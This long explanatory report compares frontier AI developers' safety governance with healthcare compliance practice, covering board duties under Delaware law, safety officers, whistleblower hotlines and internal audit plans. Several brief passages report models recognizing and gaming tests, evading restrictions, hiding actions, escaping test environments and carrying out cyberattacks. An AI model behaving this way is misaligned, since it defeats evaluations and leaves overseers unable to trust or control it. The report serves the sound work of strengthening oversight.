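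Healthcare still seems to be ahead of other industries in separating compliance from legal. May (2026), in *Are We Losing Ground?*, cites research by Ethisphere, which publishes a list of the most ethical companies. Of the compliance teams at companies on that list, 71 percent were in the legal department and 23 percent reported directly to senior leadership. May also cites a survey in which 27 percent of compliance officers under legal called the arrangement ineffective, more than double the rate for any other arrangement. The survey measured officers' opinions, so it doesn't show that companies with independent officers break fewer rules, which is the claim that OIG's advice depends on.

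### What directors owe under Delaware law

OIG's guidance is voluntary, but directors also have a legal duty to oversee compliance. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case on this duty came from healthcare. In 1994 a grand jury indicted Caremark International over payments to doctors who referred Medicare and Medicaid patients to it. Stockholders immediately began suing the directors on the company's behalf for letting this happen. The next year Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and it paid about $250 million in total.

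In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing compliance problems to the board's attention. Matos and colleagues reduce this duty to two questions a board should ask, whether a reporting system exists and whether it will routinely bring the right information to the board in time.

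Legally, the duty is easy to meet. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any system or consciously ignored the one they had, so carelessness is not enough. Allen himself called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for stockholders to win on, and courts dismiss most such cases before they can question a witness.

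*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such cases somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Management had food safety procedures, but according to the lawsuit the board had no food safety committee, didn't require managers to report on the subject, and set aside no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make some effort to oversee it. In 2021 a lower court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

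A January 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers. Stockholders accused its former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the court held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report them upward. The court added that a chief executive and a chief compliance officer probably have to watch the whole company. A few weeks later it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

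A company whose main product is frontier models would struggle to argue that model safety is less central to its business than food safety is to an ice cream maker's. Alphabet could argue this more easily because it has many other businesses. But Delaware courts have mostly applied the oversight duty to violations of law and have been reluctant to second-guess a board's judgment of ordinary business risk. State AI laws therefore affect the board's duty indirectly. California made it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, so a board that never asks whether the company follows its framework is ignoring a legal duty as well as a technical risk.

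Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This helps them legally justify delaying a profitable model, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. The Caremark duty applies as in any other corporation, so stockholders enforce it too, and any damages go to the company. Someone harmed by a model would have to bring a different kind of lawsuit.

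### The safety roles at AI developers

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared the developers' safety roles with the EU Code of Practice. The table adds OIG's compliance officer as a standard for comparison. Research and product development at an AI developer correspond to billing and patient care in health care.

| Role | Who appoints and can remove the holder | Who can override a decision | Research or product duties as well? |
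|---|---|---|---|
| OIG's compliance officer | The company, with the board guarding against reprisals | The chief executive, but the officer can go to the board | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company; protection against removal is unclear | The board; under the 2025 policy, the officer and chief executive decided on releases together | Yes, when Anthropic filled the post in 2024 |
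| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company, from several departments | Company leadership | Probably, for some members |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | No executive; the committee can reverse leadership's decisions | No, since the chief executive left it in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google; the rules are unclear | Unclear | Yes, for some leaders in 2025 |
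| EU Code: oversight committee | The company, from its board or an independent body | The Code leaves this to the company | Not expected |
| EU Code: executive who monitors risk | The company | Whoever makes the release decision | No, the Code rules it out |
| EU Code: assurance role, such as head of internal audit | The company | The Code leaves this to the company; the holder reports to the board | Not expected |

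Anthropic's officer has the title closest to compliance officer, but the appointment departs from OIG's model in an important way. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A hospital that made its head of surgery the compliance officer would fail OIG's test. There is an argument for Anthropic's choice, because a scientist who builds models can judge test results that a career compliance officer would not understand, and a founder is hard to ignore. But he would also be judging the work of his own researchers, in a company whose value depends on what they release.

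The board could compensate for this, but Anthropic's policy gives it a limited part. Under the February 2026 version, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who hold no shares in Anthropic, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little the company's models add to existing risk. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. According to its change log (Anthropic 2026), the company gave the trust regular briefings in April, along with the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

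The trust's main power is electing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. Until the trust filled the vacancy, its directors could not outvote the other three if those three voted together. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the company's planned stock market listing to put more pressure on this structure. A listing would also create many more stockholders who could bring a Caremark claim.

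OpenAI divides the work between two bodies. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Company leadership can reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse leadership's decision. Formally, this committee has more power over a release than most hospital board committees have over a bill, but it depends on others for information. If leadership overrules the advisory group, the committee needs to hear about it before the release, which could be only days later, and preferably from someone who doesn't work for the person who made the decision. OIG's independent compliance officer would make that report.

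Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left the approval of response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils as examples. In 2025 a co-founder, Shane Legg, led one of them and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. A senior council can be influential, but when three councils might be responsible for a plan, it is hard to say who failed if nobody reviewed it.

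The EU Code comes closest to OIG's design. It assigns ownership of a risk to the executives who run research or products, and monitoring to a different executive who must not run either. This division addresses the best argument for appointing a scientist to Anthropic's position. The chief scientist can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, while another executive checks that the tests took place, that nobody left out an inconvenient result, and that the decision followed the written rule. That executive could take disagreements to the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for.

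An AI developer may need to go beyond OIG's advice and let its compliance officer hold a release until the board committee has heard her, perhaps for no more than 48 hours. A hospital that discovers a billing error can repay Medicare, so it usually does little harm if the officer waits a few weeks for the next board meeting. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If the officer learns on Thursday that a required test has no result, and the launch is on Monday, the next scheduled meeting may be too late. A permanent veto would make her one of the people running the launch, which OIG's conditions are meant to prevent. With a short hold that only the committee can lift, the board still makes the decision, and the directors know about the problem when they make it.

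## Running a hotline and protecting the people who use it

A compliance officer can delay a model launch over a missing test result only if someone tells her about it before the launch. She is unlikely to discover it alone, because the few people who know are the ones who ran the test. Hospital compliance officers have the same problem with billing.

Insiders uncover a lot of fraud. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that tips exposed nearly 40 percent of cases. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors and 36 months for those found by law enforcement. Part of the gap may come from the type of fraud, since a scheme that no colleague can see will last longer and produce no tips.

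### From the first call to the board

Suppose a hospital billing clerk notices charges for physical therapy on days after the patients had gone home. She asks her supervisor, who tells her to leave it alone.

To take it further, she has to know whom to contact. According to Hooper Lundy's summary of the guidance, OIG expects the hospital to tell all staff how to reach the compliance officer directly and to post the contact details prominently, both in the building and online. The channels can include telephone, email, a website and messaging. JD Supra notes that OIG also wants the officer to poll staff occasionally to check that they know these channels exist. A poll is easy to run and is a better measure of staff awareness than the number of posters.

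The clerk then has to decide whether to give her name. OIG expects at least one anonymous channel and written policies on confidentiality and non-retaliation for every employee. The hospital explains the anonymous channel in its training. If the clerk reports anonymously, nobody at the hospital knows who she is, whereas if she reports in confidence, the compliance officer knows her name and keeps it from others as far as possible. A confidential report is easier to investigate because the officer can call her back and ask which patients were involved. A web system can allow the same follow-up with an anonymous reporter by giving her a case number and a password.

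Someone then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should handle it. A complaint about rudeness can go to human resources. The therapy charges need an investigator, and the hospital should stop submitting similar claims until she has looked at them. The supervisor who told the clerk to leave it alone should have no say in how the report is handled. OIG also expects the hospital to keep a written log of every report, which makes it much harder for anyone to lose an awkward one. Each entry should include the report's date and source, what the investigation found, what the hospital corrected, and whether it referred the matter to state or federal authorities.

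HHS OIG expects the compliance officer to be able to investigate independently, including designing the investigation and recommending changes afterward. Here she could pull every therapy claim from the past quarter and compare the dates with the discharge records. She should get the records without going through the supervisor, who might alter them first.

The hospital should also tell the clerk what came of her report. If she hears nothing, she'll reasonably assume that nobody looked into it, and she may then call a lawyer who brings qui tam suits. The hospital may not be able to tell her whether it disciplined her supervisor, but it can acknowledge the report within a few days, give her a date for the next update, and tell her at the end whether it found a problem and repaid the money.

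The last stage is escalation. Under OIG's guidance, if the compliance officer's internal committee can't settle a disagreement, she takes it to the chief executive. She can also go to the board at any time, as she would need to with a report about the chief executive. To keep her from being tempted to hesitate, a hospital can adopt a written rule that any report naming a senior executive goes to the head of the board's compliance committee the day it arrives.

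OIG also gives the internal committee the job of assessing whether the reporting system works. A company can find that out by using it.

### Calling the hotline to see who answers

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies in a field study he later published as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). He asked each company how to respond to four concerns, one each about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

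Soltes ran into at least one obstacle at 20 percent of the companies, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong web page. Many of these would have stopped a report altogether. Once a report got through, more than 90 percent of companies answered it in a timely way, which Soltes takes as evidence that companies ignore complaints less often than critics suppose.

He also found that 13 percent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, for example by accepting anonymous reports but encouraging callers to identify themselves. This was more common at companies with more recent regulatory violations and at those he predicted to have weak internal controls. The latter group also gave worse advice on bribery, and were more likely to say, without asking for more information, that it was fine to go ahead. Companies whose staff most need an anonymous channel thus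 seem somewhat more likely to discourage them from using it.

The study measured whether companies answered, but a company can answer a report and then do nothing about it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. ADT later found that staff had called more than seven times over two years about one scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been $7,000 if ADT had acted on the first call.

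A company may also investigate properly but do very little about what it finds. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems in companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper calls the usual practice. It warns that such systems can give a false impression of compliance.

Soltes suggests that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for it. An AI developer could also arrange its own test. Every quarter, its outside auditor could submit a planted concern, such as a report that a required test has no result, and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to delay a launch. This would test how the company triages reports as well as whether the hotline works. Only the auditor and one director should know that the concern is a plant.

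### Reading the number of reports

The number of hotline reports depends on how many problems there are and how willing staff are to report them, so a rise from 40 to 120 reports in a year doesn't necessarily mean that a company is getting worse. For example, a hospital with 200 problems whose staff report 60 percent of them will receive 120 reports. A hospital of the same size with 400 problems whose staff report 5 percent of them will receive only 20, so it will look better despite having twice as many problems.

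Some evidence suggests that companies with busier reporting systems do better. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* advertises up to 46 percent fewer negative news stories at companies with active hotlines, and fines lower by as much as $8 million where there is more internal reporting. NAVEX sells hotlines, and both figures are maximums rather than typical effects. The comparison also can't show that hotlines cause these outcomes, since a company with decent managers may have both a trusted hotline and fewer scandals. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that a company with few hotline reports has few problems.

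A more useful measure is the share of known problems that staff had already reported. If internal auditors at an AI developer find ten missed safety checks in a year and staff had already reported seven of them, the hotline is working fairly well. If nobody had reported any, the company should find out why.

### Who the law protects, and for telling whom

Healthcare workers have long been able to report fraud to the government under the False Claims Act, but protections written specifically for AI staff are much newer. METR summarizes their main provisions as follows.

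| | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Risk staff based in California who report a catastrophic danger; any employee based there who reports a violation of law | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; the state's general whistleblower law also covers good-faith disclosure of any violation of SB 315 | Under the Code of Practice, employees who report systemic risks to the authorities; under the Whistleblowing Directive, anyone whose contract falls under EU law |
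| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority over the problem | The same, plus the state's emergency management agency; the attorney general takes reports mainly through a Workplace Rights Hotline | Competent authorities, including the European AI Office through an online tool |
| What the company must tell staff | Clear notice of their rights, for risk staff | A workplace posting or a yearly written notice, for risk staff | The company's whistleblower policy, once a year |

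SB 53 also requires a reasonable internal process through which risk staff can report anonymously and have the report reach the company's leaders. They can use it to report evidence of a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53. California protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, even if she isn't certain. This matters because nobody can prove that a model is dangerous before it does harm.

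The protection for reports of danger covers only staff who assess or manage risk as part of their job. It wouldn't cover a product engineer in San Francisco who becomes convinced that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. The broader protection would cover her only if she reported lawbreaking, and she may not know of any. But if the company skipped a test that its safety framework requires, she can report that as a violation of SB 53. A vague framework therefore also leaves most of the staff with little they can safely report.

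California's list of permitted recipients doesn't include journalists. Illinois's protection may be broader, because the amendment to its whistleblower law doesn't specify who may receive a disclosure, and METR reads this as possibly protecting disclosure to the press or the public. No one should rely on that reading without legal advice, and METR recommends seeing a lawyer before using even an internal channel. It also points to groups that help AI employees find or pay for one.

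### What OpenAI and xAI told a survey

In 2025 both companies answered questions from the Future of Life Institute about their whistleblowing policies. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer those questions.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No |
| Who is responsible for it? | The board or its audit committee, the compliance or legal department, and human resources | Human resources |
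| Can investigators start without management's approval? | Yes, even when the report concerns senior management | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical measures to protect their identity | No |
| Does it cover violations of the company's own safety framework? | Yes | Not among the topics listed |
| Does it cover safety concerns that may break no rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover misleading statements about what a model can do? | Not among the topics listed | Yes |
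| Whom does it protect? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| Who supplies technical expertise? | The company's own AI experts, consulted in confidence | No arrangement |
| When must the company reply? | No deadline | No deadline |

OpenAI's policy comes much closer to OIG's expectations. xAI's policy would fail at the triage stage because human resources needs management's permission to look into a complaint about management. It also had no anonymous option. SB 53 has required one for risk staff since January 2026, so xAI should have changed its policy by now.

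Neither company committed to acknowledging reports by a deadline. If a company releases a model every couple of months and leaves a report about the next one unanswered for six weeks, the model can launch before anyone addresses the concern.

OpenAI also said in its survey response that its confidentiality clauses might affect some public disclosures but left staff free to report internally or to regulators. It said it had no non-disparagement clauses except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

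### The warnings at OpenAI

Despite a good written policy, OpenAI reportedly ignored security concerns that two employees emailed to top executives before the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the September *New York Times* story, the two were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge what they could do or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

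OpenAI responded that it does its best to maintain safety and takes reports and concerns seriously, according to a Korean newspaper story (이, 2026, *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*).

The *Times* saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. It is less clear that heeding it would have stopped the attack. Employees at big technology companies raise many warnings, and after a disaster people remember the ones that came true. But OpenAI handled this one poorly whether or not the employees were right, because it answered their safety question by talking about the schedule. A compliance officer would have logged the concern, asked someone outside the launch team to assess the monitoring, and told the board committee if the tests went ahead without a proper answer.

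Telling the board may not have helped. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

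OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. The spokesperson added that its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". The company also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. That is a serious response, though it came after the Hugging Face attack.

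So a report can reach the board and still change little for years. A written log would show which directors knew what and when, which would matter if stockholders brought a Caremark claim, but it wouldn't force the board to act.

David Robinson's complaint was different. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, and that models have become too capable for that approach (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful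 planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

OpenAI said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring.

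Robinson had helped write the rules and thought a company could follow them and still be careless. An ordinary compliance hotline would have had trouble classifying his complaint because he wasn't reporting a violation.

### Concerns that break no rule

Many of the most important concerns at an AI developer will be like Robinson's or the product engineer's fear about the pathogen. An engineer who thinks a model behaved differently because it recognized a test has no evidence comparable to the billing clerk's discharge records, and a competent colleague may disagree with her.

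The hospital equivalent is the incident report, in which a nurse records a fall or a medication error whether or not anyone broke a rule. But people report only what strikes them as unusual, and a nurse who sees bedsores every week may stop thinking of them as incidents. Engineers who watch models cheat on tests every day may become just as used to it, so a developer should list the kinds of behavior it always wants reported, such as a model getting around a restriction or hiding what it did.

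The developer needs a different procedure for concerns that are matters of judgment than for violations. The compliance officer could ask two qualified people from outside the project to answer the concern in writing by a fixed date, and before any upcoming release. The concern and the answer would go to whoever approves the release. They would also go to the board committee if the two reviewers agree with the reporter or can't tell who is right.

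Researchers at frontier AI developers argue about risk all the time, and no company can commission a review of every argument. To limit the number of reports, a company could reasonably ask anyone raising a concern to write down what they observed, what harm could follow and what evidence would change their mind. That takes perhaps an hour, which should discourage idle complaints without deterring anyone who is seriously worried.

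The reviewers may share the company's blind spots, and the same executives still make the decision. But the procedure does stop them from answering a safety question by citing a deadline. It also lets the officer pass on a complaint like Robinson's. If eleven people in four teams each report that they had no time to finish their tests, she can take that to the board as a finding about the pace of work, even though none of them reported a violation.

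### Small teams

If only six people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it anonymously. The technical detail that makes a report useful also reduces the number of people who could have written it. AI makes guessing easier, because an agent can search years of messages and documents for whoever used a certain phrase or opened a certain file.

A developer can better hide who made a report by having an outside firm take the reports. More than 90 percent of the companies in Soltes's study did this. The intake system should run outside the company's network, and the firm should rewrite each report before passing it on. The investigator can also disguise why she is checking records. If the compliance team checks the records of three randomly chosen evaluations every month, a fourth check prompted by a report looks routine.

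Even so, the manager will sometimes guess correctly. The company then has to rely on preventing retaliation, which is hard to spot because it rarely begins with a dismissal. The reporter may stop getting invitations to meetings, or lose access to computing power for her research. The compliance officer could review pay, promotions, project assignments and computing budgets for the next 18 months and ask the manager to explain any that got worse. The review would cover all six people to avoid singling out the reporter. This seems more dependable than anonymity in a group that small, though a patient manager could still retaliate after the 18 months end.

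### Secrets worth keeping

Some of what a reporter knows is dangerous to disclose. A complaint that a model gives good instructions for making a pathogen may contain those instructions, and a complaint about weak security could help thieves. OpenAI has reason to worry about thieves. In October 2026, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company.

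But a company can also call something secret because it is embarrassing, and staff may not be able to tell when it is doing so. Days before that arrest, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed that talking to outside evaluators can be risky. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah 2026) argues that a developer under voluntary self-policing shares only what it wants to share, though all three authors campaign on the subject or help whistleblowers.

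The developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of people and authorities staff may always report to, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. It would include the compliance officer, a named director, the outside auditor, and the state, federal and European authorities that staff already have legal protection for contacting. The list would give a secure way to send documents to each of them. It would also include instructions for describing a dangerous capability without reproducing the dangerous details, which the recipient could inspect later on the company's premises.

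This arrangement lets the company keep its secrets from competitors and spies, but not from everyone responsible for oversight. Journalists would not be among the permitted recipients, and some employees will feel that this leaves them with nowhere to go if the authorities do nothing. The arrangement also depends on the authorities having staff who can understand a model's test results and store them safely, and a state attorney general's office may have few such people.

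## Assessing risk and auditing from inside the company

A hotline reveals only the problems that someone notices and reports. If an update to a hospital's billing software has put the wrong code on every X-ray since March, the clerks may see nothing odd, so nobody calls. The hospital has to look for errors like this through risk assessment, monitoring and internal audits.

In a risk assessment, a hospital works out where it is most likely to break the rules and how much harm would follow. Monitoring is routine checking by the people who run a process, such as a billing manager's weekly look at rejected claims. In an internal audit, employees who have no part in the process examine it from time to time and report whether it works. The billing manager will usually spot trouble sooner than an auditor, but she has a reason to explain it away.

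### How a hospital connects them

HHS OIG expects a risk assessment at least once a year. The internal compliance committee gathers information from inside and outside the hospital, ranks the risks and decides which to address. The ranking determines the year's work plan, including the audit schedule. Some monitoring continues regardless of the ranking, such as a monthly check that no staff member is on the federal exclusion list.

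Even a small clinic can use a spreadsheet to find billing that might need an audit. Suppose one doctor bills code 99214 for 90 percent of his visits and his colleagues bill it for 45 percent. He may see sicker patients, but the committee now knows where to send an auditor.

Say the committee ranks office visits first in January. In April an auditor compares a sample of bills with the charts and traces most of the errors to two clinics, where a template fills in examinations the doctors never performed. The hospital fixes the template, and the clinic managers check 20 charts a month for six months. If the errors stop, office visits might fall to fourth in the next ranking, and the auditor can move on to a hospice the hospital has just bought. If the errors continue, office visits stay first, and she tries to find out why the fix failed.

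Waltz, a healthcare lawyer quoted in *Risk managers valued in compliance program guidance from OIG*, says OIG doesn't want people wasting time auditing a problem they have already fixed. But she and a client once objected to a required risk assessment because it seemed so undefined that they couldn't tell what OIG would measure them against. AI developers can expect the same difficulty, with far less experience to guide them.

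### The case for auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI developers should have a team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, as is already common at listed companies. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If the executive in charge of risk reports that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

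OIG's advice differs slightly in suggesting that a company may have compliance auditors who report to the compliance officer. These auditors can check the research and product teams but are badly placed to criticize the compliance officer's own work, whereas Schuett's auditors could do both.

Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities might mislead the board. The company may never have tested for a particular capability, or the results may not predict what the model does outside the laboratory. The researchers who build a model often test it themselves during training, and they may play down a worrying result. A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Auditors could question how the team chose its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results.

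The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. He acknowledges that auditors would annoy busy researchers and could delay a release by weeks or months.

### Which developers have one

Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed, from public information, to have an internal audit function. The EU Code of Practice now expects something close to one. The person in the Code's assurance role has to assure the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, with support from internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

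In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the developers' safety frameworks with this requirement, and none described an audit function for safety as a whole. Anthropic's framework required audits of its security program at a certain level of model capability and sent the findings to management. OpenAI's required regular outside security audits for models at its High level. Google DeepMind's mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and Meta's and xAI's didn't mention an audit function. Security audits are valuable, but they wouldn't reveal that a team had skipped a bioweapons test. Some of these companies probably have internal financial auditors, who could also audit safety if the board told them to and gave them the experts.

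The White House accord may change this by the end of December, depending on how the companies read it. The September text gives the internal team an auditor's job, but Stan reports that the December statement describes a team to "monitor model safety". A company could meet the deadline with a team that monitors its models and reports to the head of research, while nobody checks the team. The difference in wording may just be loose drafting, since the accord also calls for internal auditors' reports to reach a board committee.

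### Four choices in designing the function

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, wrote partly to help companies meet the EU requirement. They work through what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They divide the subject matter into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost and disruption | How quickly findings go out of date |
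|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests show what the model can really do, and whether filters block harmful answers | High | Quickly |
| System | Protection of the weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | Less quickly |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, what they know when they decide, and whether problems reach the board | Low | Slowly |

An audit of only one level of a company can miss problems at another. Auditors who examine only the systems may confirm that staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) without learning how often jailbreaks succeed. If they examine only governance, they may find excellent committees but not discover that the controls those committees oversee are broken. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents in 2017, but its staff failed to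 patch known vulnerabilities, and hackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues are probably too optimistic about how long governance findings stay accurate. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave its trust new powers in April.

A company deciding who will staff its internal audit mainly has to weigh secrecy against the appearance of independence. Employees know the company and can examine secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may object that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it needs access to those secrets and may also hope to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with an employee as head of internal audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. This takes more coordination, and someone has to decide in advance who is responsible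 for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, and audit the most dangerous areas more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. They would also reserve some capacity for unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks. For systems that produce logs, software can check the controls continuously, which spares staff many interviews and document requests, but then someone has to audit the software. Revising the audit plan requires far fewer resources than doing more audits, because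 it mostly takes the head of audit's time.

The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues propose letting general auditors read policies and governance records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists would examine weights and test logs in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. A company can also limit the time and number of queries auditors get, as OpenAI did when it let the testing group Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of two models.

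Auditors can sometimes do useful work with less access. METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist to review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged where the evidence was strong or limited. But auditors who see only policies and procedures can confirm that the company designed a control sensibly, but not that anyone follows it. If the company won't show them more, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

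### A year's plan for an invented developer

Suppose a developer releases a model every February, May, August and November. Its three auditors can each spend 140 days a year on audits, and the developer buys another 80 days from outside specialists, for a total of 500 days. The developer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm, and multiplies the two scores.

| Risk | Score | What the auditors do | When | Days |
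|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss a dangerous capability | 4 × 5 = 20 | Rerun a sample of tests and question how the team chose them | January–March | 100 |
| A model under test breaks into outside systems | 4 × 4 = 16 | Look for ways out of the test environments | April–June | 100 |
| Someone steals the weights | 3 × 5 = 15 | Compare the people who have access with those who need it | July–September | 80 |
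| A release goes ahead without the required approvals | 3 × 4 = 12 | Trace each release from test results to signatures | October | 60 |
| Staff respond too slowly to misuse by customers | 3 × 3 = 9 | Stage an incident and time the response | November–December | 60 |

The larger figures follow Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, which allots 80 to 100 days to each audit. Of the remaining 100 days, 30 go to checking old findings and 70 are held in reserve, enough for two auditors to spend seven weeks on something unexpected.

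This plan's weakness is in its first row. The auditors finish in March, having examined the tests for the February model. In June the testing team replaces half of its tests because newer models have started to recognize them. The models released in August, November and the following February all depend on tests that no auditor has examined, and the next audit doesn't finish until a month after the last of those releases.

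The company could instead split the same 100 auditor days across the year, with 40 for a first audit in January and 20 before each of the May, August and November releases. Twenty days is one working week for four auditors, who would check only what has changed, rerun a few tests, and confirm that bad results reached whoever approves the release. The first audit would be less thorough, and the testing team would have to work with auditors at its busiest times. That seems worth it for the top risk, but doing it for all five would exhaust the auditors and the testing team.

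The ranking can also go out of date within months. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model, and by November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. Their illustrative list of five risks, from December 2025, doesn't include a model breaking out of a test environment, which OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A developer should therefore revisit its ranking at least every quarter and keep some days in reserve.

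Multiplying likelihood by harm can also rank catastrophes too low. A catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, with a likelihood of 1 and a harm of 5, scores only 5, well below the slow response to customers' misuse. The company should therefore audit, at fixed intervals, its defenses against every risk with a harm score of 5, however low the total score.

### How internal audits go wrong

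An auditor who doesn't understand the work tends to check the paperwork around it. In healthcare, a coder can confirm that a bill for a heart scan matches the chart, but not that the patient needed the scan. OIG therefore wants a clinician to review medical necessity in every claims audit. Ropes & Gray's *New guidance from HHS OIG offers insights for health care compliance programs* (2024) notes that this may go beyond common practice, since companies often leave at least some audits to coders or compliance staff. At an AI developer, the equivalent auditor would confirm that the team ran all 12 tests on its list, but miss that the testers gave the model tools too poor for it to pass them. A board can suspect this problem if auditors report many missing signatures but never conclude that an expert got something wrong.

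Schuett thinks developers should train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing, because few people know both fields. A developer can also have its own safety researchers help with audits, but they shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design.

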